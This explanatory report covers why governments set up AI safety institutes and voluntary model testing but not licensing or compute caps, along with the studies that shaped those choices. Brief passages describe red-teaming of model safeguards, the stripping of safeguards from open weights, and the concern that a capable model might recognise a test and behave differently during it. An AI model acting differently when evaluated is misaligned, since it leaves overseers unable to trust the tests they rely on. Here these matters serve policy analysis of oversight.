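# Why governments adopted safety institutes and voluntary testing but not licensing or compute caps

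## What is the difference between testing, licensing and capping a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2023 and 2024 governments commissioned studies of the harm such models might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems, or escaping their developers' control. Several governments then founded AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, usually without power to block a release. Companies agreed to let the institutes examine their models. Almost no government required companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, or capped the computation anyone may use to train one. People disagree about why. The proposed explanations are cost and missing legal authority, industry opposition, elections, rivalry with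 China, and the lack of a demonstrated danger.

Testing, licensing and capping are all called AI regulation, but they differ in who has to act, when, and what happens to a company that refuses.

### From advice to prohibition

Guidance is the least binding measure, because a developer that ignores it breaks no rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the department to write more such guidance, including procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023).

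In voluntary testing, a developer lets a government body evaluate a model, though no law requires it to. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release and, CIO Dive reported, keep assessing them afterwards. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and, according to MeriTalk, had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A company that declines to sign faces no penalty. A comparison of AI safety institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, summarised in Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024), found that the institutes have very little regulatory authority, though being part of government gives them some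 leverage over reluctant companies.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford pointed out that a company can drop such a promise at any time, for any reason, with few immediate consequences. California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025 reproduced in the database AGORA (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a framework, review it every year and comply with it. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but the developer still writes the content and decides how much risk is too much.

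Mandatory reporting requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing or what has gone wrong, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report planned and current training of very large models, the measures protecting those models from theft, and the results of red-teaming. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces the same civil penalty.

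Liability applies after someone has been hurt. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person has to show that the developer was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by what comparable companies do. Wildeford concluded from this that voluntary practices can become a legal standard without a new statute. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable care. In both cases, no official tells the developer what to do beforehand or can refuse it permission, so a confident or reckless company can go ahead and risk a lawsuit.

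Under licensing, no one may train or release a model until an authority permits it. If the authority doesn't respond, the developer must wait, whereas under a reporting rule it could carry on. Training or releasing a model without a licence is an offence even if no harm follows. Proposals differ in what they would license. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four included official approval of individual training runs, two included licences for developers or users, and three relied on licences built into the chips' firmware.

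Testing can become de facto licensing if developers wait for government consent that no law requires. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up early government access to the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing or mandatory clearance. That matches the order's text, but the text does not establish whether a company feels free to release a model while officials are still unhappy with it.

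A compute cap, the strictest of these measures, limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. If developers can get permission to exceed the limit, the cap amounts to a licensing requirement for models above it. Otherwise, training above the limit is banned outright.

### Counting the computation

Caps and many less strict requirements depend on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Heim and Koessler (2024) stressed in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this is a total, not a speed. The total depends on how fast the chips run and for how long. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Executive Order 14110 used both. It set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and one of 10^20 operations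 per second for the computing clusters that owners had to report.

For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the developer trains it on. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

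For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total that Meta reported. About 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed would take a week to do the same work.

The formula is less straightforward for models known as mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters. Which parameters are counted can decide which rules apply. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives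 about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, about twenty times too high. The European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) therefore offer the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. They also accept an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. Either estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not matter for the Llama model, since no legal threshold lies near 3.8 × 10^25.

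SB 53 counts the computation used in the developer's later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the original run, because later training usually made up about 1 per cent of the total when they wrote, and developers repeat it too often for constant re-measurement to be practical. They acknowledged that later training can still raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

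### Why a threshold is not a cap

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that place it in the strictest class. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Llama run used nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

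A provider may keep training a model after it crosses the European threshold. According to the Act's *Recital 112*, the provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 93* it may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are strong powers, but unlike under a licence, the model may go on sale first, and the Commission then has to find a reason to act.

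A cap limits how much compute a training run may use. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put runs above 10^22 FLOP under monitoring and forbid any above 10^24. According to the paper, the upper limit is slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. An example scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay since revised, would require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and forbid any above 10^27. The table shows what each rule would mean for a developer that repeated the Llama run today, assuming it was large enough for all of them to apply.

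| Rule | Line in FLOP | Effect on a run of 3.8 × 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft superintelligence agreement (proposal) | Monitoring above 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Duties above 10^25 | Allowed, with notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal) | Registration above 10^25, limit at 10^27 | Allowed once registered |
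| SB 53 (in force) | Duties above 10^26 | Allowed, no duties under the law |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Reporting above 10^26 | Would have been allowed without a report |

Computation is a much better basis for a threshold than for a cap. Heim and Koessler defended it as an "initial filter" because regulators can measure it cheaply, outsiders can check it, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But some large models are harmless, some small ones may be dangerous, and as methods improve, the same ability takes less computation to reach. They concluded that crossing the threshold should bring closer scrutiny but should not by itself decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions, which is what a cap does. The superintelligence treaty caps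 computation even though its drafters wrote that they would prefer a limit based on what a trained system can do. Nobody can test a system before it exists, so a rule meant to prevent training has to rely on something measurable before training starts.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Most leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions, so the company can add a safeguard, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Meta, by contrast, published the 405 billion weights of Llama 3. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes and can be copied onto a single ordinary hard drive, though running the model takes far more expensive equipment.

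Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot delete their copies. Executive Order 14110 named this removal of safeguards as a security risk of widely available weights, while also recognizing substantial benefits to innovation. A recall order can do little more than make a company take down its own download page. Weight controls, meaning legal limits on publishing, exporting or storing weights, therefore work only if they apply before release. The same is true of testing, because an institute that finds a dangerous ability a month after release can warn people about it, but nobody can retrieve the copies.

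### Studies, uptake and influence

A commissioned study is a report on AI risk that a government ordered, paid for or convened, whether or not it endorsed the findings. Executive Order 14110 directed the Defense Department to contract with the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, for a study of AI and biological threats. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report from about 100 experts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a report on frontier AI when he vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024.

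Uptake means that a government did what a study recommended, while influence means that it did so because of the study, which is much harder to show. SB 53 is a case of uptake, and its preamble suggests two possible causes. The legislature cited the governor's report and praised the principles of the working group that produced it, but also noted that the major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as an industry practice. Legislators may have followed the experts, or they may have written into law what the companies were already doing. The citation is weak evidence either way, because politicians often cite reports that support a decision they have already made. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, identifies a further complication, which is that the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on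 American and European rules at the same time. One co-author of the governor's report also helped lead the drafting of part of the EU's code of practice. When the same people advise on a study and a law, similarities between the two are weak evidence that either one shaped the other.

### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing AI risk, until then a topic mainly for specialist conferences. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, while European legislators hurried to cover the new chatbots in the AI Act, which they had begun drafting before ChatGPT appeared. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. On 1 November, ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States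 each announced a safety institute that month.

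## What did the commissioned risk studies of 2023 and 2024 recommend?

Between October 2023 and September 2024, governments and the United Nations published or received seven prominent studies of advanced AI and its risks. Only one recommended licensing, a limit on training computation and criminal liability. A small contractor wrote it for the US State Department, which did not endorse it. Most of the others did not recommend new laws, and one recommended that the US government leave model weights unrestricted for now. The National Academies' study of biological threats and the California governor's expert report were ordered in the same period but did not come out until 2025.

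### The Gladstone plan

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the contract, worth $250,000, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The brothers who ran it, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials since 2021. They said many officials agreed the risks were significant but told them another team or department was responsible.

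The company worked for thirteen months, spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI developers, cloud companies and safety organisations, and delivered its plan on 26 February 2024. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) treated the weaponization of AI, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and the loss of control over AI systems as threats to national security. They argued that the government had to step in because competition pushes the leading developers to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security.

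The bureau had wanted to know whether to monitor AI, but the authors proposed a programme for the whole government. A nonproliferation bureau cannot create a regulator or a criminal offence, so it could not have carried out most of the plan. According to the first page, the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government.

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. It opens with steps for the executive branch to take within one to three years, because ordinary policymaking might be too slow. These steps include an AI Observatory to track the technology, an interagency task force, controls on the supply chain for advanced chips, and mandatory interim safeguards for developers. The safeguards are the most difficult step, because an agency needs statutory authority to give a company orders. The authors named existing laws that might provide it, including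 the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, but they acknowledged that these laws might not apply. In that case, even under this plan, the most demanding of the period's studies, the government would ask developers to adopt safeguards voluntarily.

Agencies would use the time gained to prepare for emergencies by training officials, agreeing on the warning signs of a serious AI incident and writing contingency plans for particular scenarios. Gladstone sells training to the government, so it stood to gain from the training recommendation, though it had no such obvious interest in most of the others.

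The research part recommends that the government fund work on AI safety, including alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It also calls for safety and security standards. It cautions that an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that a developer running its own evaluation can skew the result. A capable enough model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The voluntary testing that governments later adopted depends on evaluations with these limits.

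For the longer term, four years or more, Harris and colleagues proposed that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) that could make rules and issue licences. TIME reported that frontier companies would need the agency's permission to train and deploy models above one compute threshold, and that training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise this upper limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. Harris and colleagues also wanted the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

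The liability regime would run alongside the licences. Developers would owe a duty of care covering accidental harm, intrusion into other people's computer systems and the theft of model weights. A developer could opt into a stricter licensing tier in return for protection from strict liability. Criminal penalties would apply to the most serious breaches. In an emergency, officials could suspend licences, order a company to stop or, in extreme cases, halt development generally. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

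The final part extends the system abroad. The authors asked the United States to build agreement on the risks, write the safeguards into international law and set up an International AI Agency to check that countries complied. A separate arrangement with allies would control the supply of chips and other components. As one means of enforcement, they suggested granting export licences only for chips with technology that could reveal their use in large training runs.

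### Why the thresholds were only examples

The authors based limits on a breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current state of the art. Their example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, under worst-case assumptions. Regulators would choose their own figure based on how much warning the contingency planners needed.

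GPT-4 provides a simplified example. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. At full speed, an A100 chip performs about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 18 months. An actor with about 1,400 such chips could therefore match GPT-4 in 18 months, and one with 14,000 could do it in eight weeks. To keep unlicensed actors from doing it in less than 18 months, a government would have to limit each of them to roughly 1,400 chips. That limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the computation needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, 700 chips would be enough after one year and 350 after two.

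In the plan's worked example, the licensing tiers began at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Duties grew stricter with each tier, and developers were not yet allowed to train models in the top one. A model in the lowest tier would also move up if it scored 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. Readers took the example numbers as proposals and attacked them. On Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 was already above the top threshold, and the Llama 3 training run, which Meta reported a few months later, would have been illegal.

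Edouard Harris answered that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". The plan included them to show how a regulator could calculate mutually consistent licensing thresholds. He explained that any fixed number might soon be out of date because the field was moving so fast, which was also why the plan gave the agency wide freedom to set its own rules.

The correction is fair, and the halving of computation needs shows why the authors avoided a fixed number. But the correction applies only to the numbers. The plan did recommend licensing and a cap, so a critic who opposes any legal limit on training can accept that 10^25 was an illustration and still object to the plan. The example also mattered politically, because it was the only indication of how strict the authors expected a regulator to be.

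### Objections to the plan, and the replies

Greg Allen, who directed the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to outlaw training runs above a threshold. He expected it to keep using thresholds only to trigger duties such as reporting, "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Allen was predicting policy and did not argue that a cap would fail to reduce the danger. The authors expected many people in the industry to find their recommendations overzealous.

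Allen did raise a practical objection to a ban on open weights. He said that American law reaches only so far and asked whether a ban would simply drive open-source developers to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that the authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives. They were persuaded because users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and because publication is irreversible. His answer explains why someone would want a ban but does not meet Allen's objection, since publication in Europe would be just as irreversible. Only the international part of the plan addresses that problem, and the plan puts a treaty last.

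David Bader, who directs the data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) described him as favouring the plan, so he seems to have objected more to the report's tone than to its measures.

The authors relayed alarming remarks by staff at leading developers. These are good evidence that some insiders were frightened, but a few remarks from more than 200 conversations do not show how common such worries were. Before accepting a new federal agency on this evidence, a sceptic could reasonably ask what proportion of insiders thought their employer was unprepared.

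On competitiveness, Harris and colleagues conceded that excessive regulation could harm innovation and might strengthen foreign chipmakers. They replied that their rules would apply to only a few developers at the frontier, and that better security would stop rivals from stealing American models. The strength of that reply depends on where the agency sets its thresholds. A licence required only for models well beyond anything on sale would place no burden on most companies, but one starting at 10^24 FLOP would have covered products that customers were already using.

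By June 2024 Gladstone AI was asking for less. In a published guide, the company urged Congress to explore tiered licensing for developers, chip suppliers and data centre providers, to hold open hearings on licensing and liability, and to protect whistleblowers (Gladstone AI, 2024). It still wanted developers to demonstrate a model's safety before building it, but it did not mention a cap on computation in its announcement.

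### Britain's papers for the Bletchley summit

The British government published three papers in the last week of October 2023, days before the summit. Two of them described risks. One, a discussion paper, covered misuse, harms to society and loss of control, and concluded that more research was necessary. It also said that companies might not have enough economic incentive to build adequate safeguards, and that adequate safety standards for future risks did not yet exist. Economists often treat weak incentives of this kind as grounds for regulation, but the UK government concluded only that countries should build a shared understanding of the risks and work together to reduce them.

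The companion paper from the UK government's science office, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), drew on more than 50 experts and described five scenarios for AI in 2030. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. It added that many of the people predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it. The paper referred to licensing only indirectly, saying that interventions such as "approval processes" could help manage risks, and stated that it was not setting out policy responses.

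The third paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), described nine processes for companies to follow, six of which leading companies had already committed to in July 2023. The nine included testing by outside evaluators, protecting model weights, reporting to governments and monitoring misuse. Some of the paper's recommendations were demanding, such as letting evaluators fine-tune a model and examine versions without safeguards. It also recommended that developers decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and prepare to pause training or deployment if they reach it without the promised protections.

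Before training, a developer would give the government a description of the model and the computation it planned to use, evidence from smaller models, and an argument that the training run was safe enough to carry out. A licence application would contain much the same material, but no official would have to approve this submission. The UK government called the list of policies a potential menu and stressed that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of them.

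Six companies published their safety policies on 27 October, the same day as this paper, in response to a request the technology secretary had made the month before, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. This is good evidence that a minister's request can get companies to publish documents. The companies had written their policies before the government released the paper, so the policies are not evidence that they followed its advice.

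### A scientific report without recommendations

The countries at the Bletchley summit backed an international review of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* appeared in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

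The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI made no policy recommendations, because the governments that commissioned it had excluded them from its remit when they announced the project. The experts reviewed what general-purpose AI could do, what harm it might cause and which technical methods could reduce that harm. They disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, and they found that no known technical method gave strong assurance against harm. Supporters of licensing could cite that finding as a reason to make developers wait, while opponents could answer that a licensing authority would have no reliable test on which to base its approvals.

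### Open weights, and how much evidence to wait for

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to give advice on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the task and held a public consultation that drew 332 comments. Unlike Bengio's experts, NTIA staff were instructed to make policy and regulatory recommendations, so they could recommend restrictions.

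In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered three options: restricting model weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. In July 2024 it chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

The staff reached that view by looking at marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. If a published model can explain how to make a poison, but people can find the same instructions with a search engine, the marginal risk is small even though the poison is dangerous. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also lists benefits that a ban would forfeit. Open weights let smaller organisations take part in AI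 research, reduce the control that a few companies have over the market, and let a hospital use a model without sending patient data to its developer.

NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it, possibly by restricting access to models. The government would encourage standards, compel audits and disclosure if appropriate, and measure how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. If open models trail by a year, officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have about a year to decide what to do before anyone can download something similar. If the gap shrinks to a month, monitoring gives them little help.

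Five months earlier, Gladstone had urged the same government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, Gladstone concluded that the government should act without waiting for proof of harm. NTIA wanted evidence of added harm before restricting publication, which had known benefits. But it acknowledged that without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

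### What the United Nations asked for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended seven measures, none of which would impose requirements on developers: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and skills, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and an AI office within the UN secretariat.

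The members considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, similar to the one Gladstone proposed. They decided not to recommend it for the time being, but said governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

UN members quickly took up two of the seven recommendations. Three days after the report appeared, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. They did not create the fund but asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the panel, with 40 experts, and asked it to write summaries that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Governments had already been negotiating the compact for months, so the final report cannot have been its main cause. The advisory body's interim report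 of December 2023 and its later discussions with diplomats may have had more effect.

### The recommendations compared

In the table, a measure is binding if a developer or supplier would break the law by ignoring it. Bengio's report and the British science office's paper are missing because neither made policy recommendations.

| Study | Measure | Who must act | New law needed? | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
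| Harris and colleagues | Observatory, task force, contingency plans | US agencies | No | No |
| Harris and colleagues | Interim safeguards for developers | US executive branch | Unclear | Yes, unless the voluntary fallback applied |
| Harris and colleagues | Safety research and standards | US agencies, with money from Congress | Funding only | No |
| Harris and colleagues | Licensing agency, compute cap | Congress | Yes | Yes |
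| Harris and colleagues | Civil and criminal liability | Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Harris and colleagues | Chip supply controls | US executive branch and allies | Partly | Yes |
| Harris and colleagues | International agency and safeguards | National governments | Yes, a treaty | Yes, through national law |
| UK government, discussion paper | More research, shared understanding | Governments and researchers | No | No |
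| UK government, company processes | Nine safety processes | Developers | No | No |
| NTIA | Monitoring, no restriction of weights for now | US agencies | No | No |
| NTIA | Audits and disclosure | US government and developers | Probably, if compulsory | Only if compelled |
| UN advisory body | Panel, dialogue, fund and four other measures | UN members and secretariat | No | No |

### Few governments received advice to license

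Apart from Gladstone's, the studies together recommended research programmes, published safety policies, monitoring of open models and a UN panel, but no licences or compute caps. The absence of licensing and caps therefore partly reflects what the studies recommended. Of the governments that commissioned these studies, only the American one was advised to adopt licensing, and that advice came from Gladstone, a contractor hired by a bureau that could not issue licences.

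But governments also decide what the studies they commission will cover. Britain had committed itself to what it called a pro-innovation approach in March 2023, seven months before its papers came out, and the countries behind Bengio's report ruled out recommendations before the experts started work. A government that does not want licensing can order a study that will never raise the subject. The lack of a recommendation may then result from the government's reluctance and does little to explain that reluctance. NTIA, by contrast, could have recommended restrictions and gave reasons for not doing so.

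Officials also did not need commissioned studies to hear about licensing, since even OpenAI was advocating it in 2023. The selection of studies can explain why governments ignored so little of the advice they had paid for, but it does not explain why they did not adopt licensing when others proposed it.

Comparing the measures within the Gladstone plan is a fairer test, because Gladstone proposed research, standards, chip controls, licences and liability to the same government in one document. If the government adopted only some of them, neither Gladstone's reputation nor the report's alarming tone can explain the difference. However, the United States tightened chip export controls in October 2022 and announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, both before Gladstone delivered the plan, so neither counts as uptake of it.

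## Did governments create safety institutes and voluntary testing because of the studies?

Governments mostly did not create safety institutes and voluntary testing because of the studies. Companies made their first promises about testing to the White House in July 2023, three months before the earliest of the commissioned studies came out. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes that autumn, months before Gladstone delivered its plan. The British government's own risk paper is more likely to have had influence, but more on what the British institute tested than on the decision to create it.

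### Eight institutes and a network

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first safety institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Ministers argued that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, and that only a government had the secret knowledge needed to test for threats to national security. They wrote that the institute "is not a regulator".

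The American institute followed on 1 November, when the White House published *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) during the Bletchley summit. The institute was part of NIST and would help carry out work that President Biden had assigned to the Commerce Department two days earlier in Executive Order 14110. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), that work included standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, as well as test environments for researchers.

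Six more countries had institutes by early 2025.

| Country | Launch | Home and main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 2 November 2023 | Technology ministry; model testing, safety research, information sharing |
| United States | 1 November 2023 (announced) | NIST; standards, guidance, model testing |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency; guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
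| Singapore | May 2024 | A centre at Nanyang Technological University; research on testing and safer model design |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Innovation ministry, with national research bodies; safety research |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | A state electronics research institute; risk evaluation, technical and policy research |
| India | 30 January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission; research through universities, on bias and deepfakes among other subjects |
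| France | 31 January 2025 | Coordinates existing state bodies for cybersecurity, computing research and measurement |

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, launched an international network of these bodies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its first members were Australia, Kenya, the European Union and all the countries in the table except India. The EU's member body, the AI Office, is unusual because it also enforces a law. Before first meeting in San Francisco that November, the members ran a joint testing exercise and agreed on a statement about risk assessment, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

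The network, since renamed, finished its first guidance on good testing practice in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and getting a model to perform at its full ability. The French institute added that evaluators with little time should first establish whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For most institutes, the company that built the model makes that decision.

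### How a voluntary test works

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that the institute could not test every model on the market. It chose models by their likely risk, which it estimated from the computation used to train them and how easily people would be able to get them.

The institute and the developer then sign an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these memorandums of understanding as not legally binding.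 The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Next the developer provides access, usually more than customers get. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, so evaluators measuring that ability need a version that does not refuse. NIST says developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators who want to attack the safeguards themselves need other material. OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and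 UK AISI* (2025).

For the evaluation itself, the UK AI Safety Institute described four techniques:

- Automated question sets, which are quick and broad but shallow. The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023.
- Red-teaming by specialists, who use the results of the question sets to decide where to probe.
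- Human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine. This is the closest of the four to the marginal risk that NTIA wanted to measure.
- Agent evaluations, which set the model a long task with tools such as a web browser and see how far it gets unaided.

The institute acknowledged weaknesses in the early results. It worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether language models help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and concluded that they might, on a limited number of tasks. But this conclusion was based on expert judgement, and nobody had measured how novices did without a model.

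Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do. Sometimes this happens once, before a launch, but it can also be repeated many times. From May to August 2025, the British institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. The two met roughly every week.

The British institute cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It also refuses to certify models as safe, does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and publishes only some of its findings. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the public cannot tell whether a company released a model against the institute's advice.

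Testing can also go wrong. OpenAI reported that on 28 July 2026 the British institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers during cyber evaluations of OpenAI's models. Staff stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

### What companies promised, and what they did

In May 2023 Vice President Harris called the heads of leading AI companies to a meeting. In July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered marking AI-generated content,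 publishing reports on models' capabilities and limits, researching harm to society, and using AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version was narrower than this list suggests. It covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so it did not apply to a model that merely matched GPT-4. The companies also said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects took effect, which made the commitments formally an interim measure. British ministers similarly described their institute as a first step that would inform later regulation.

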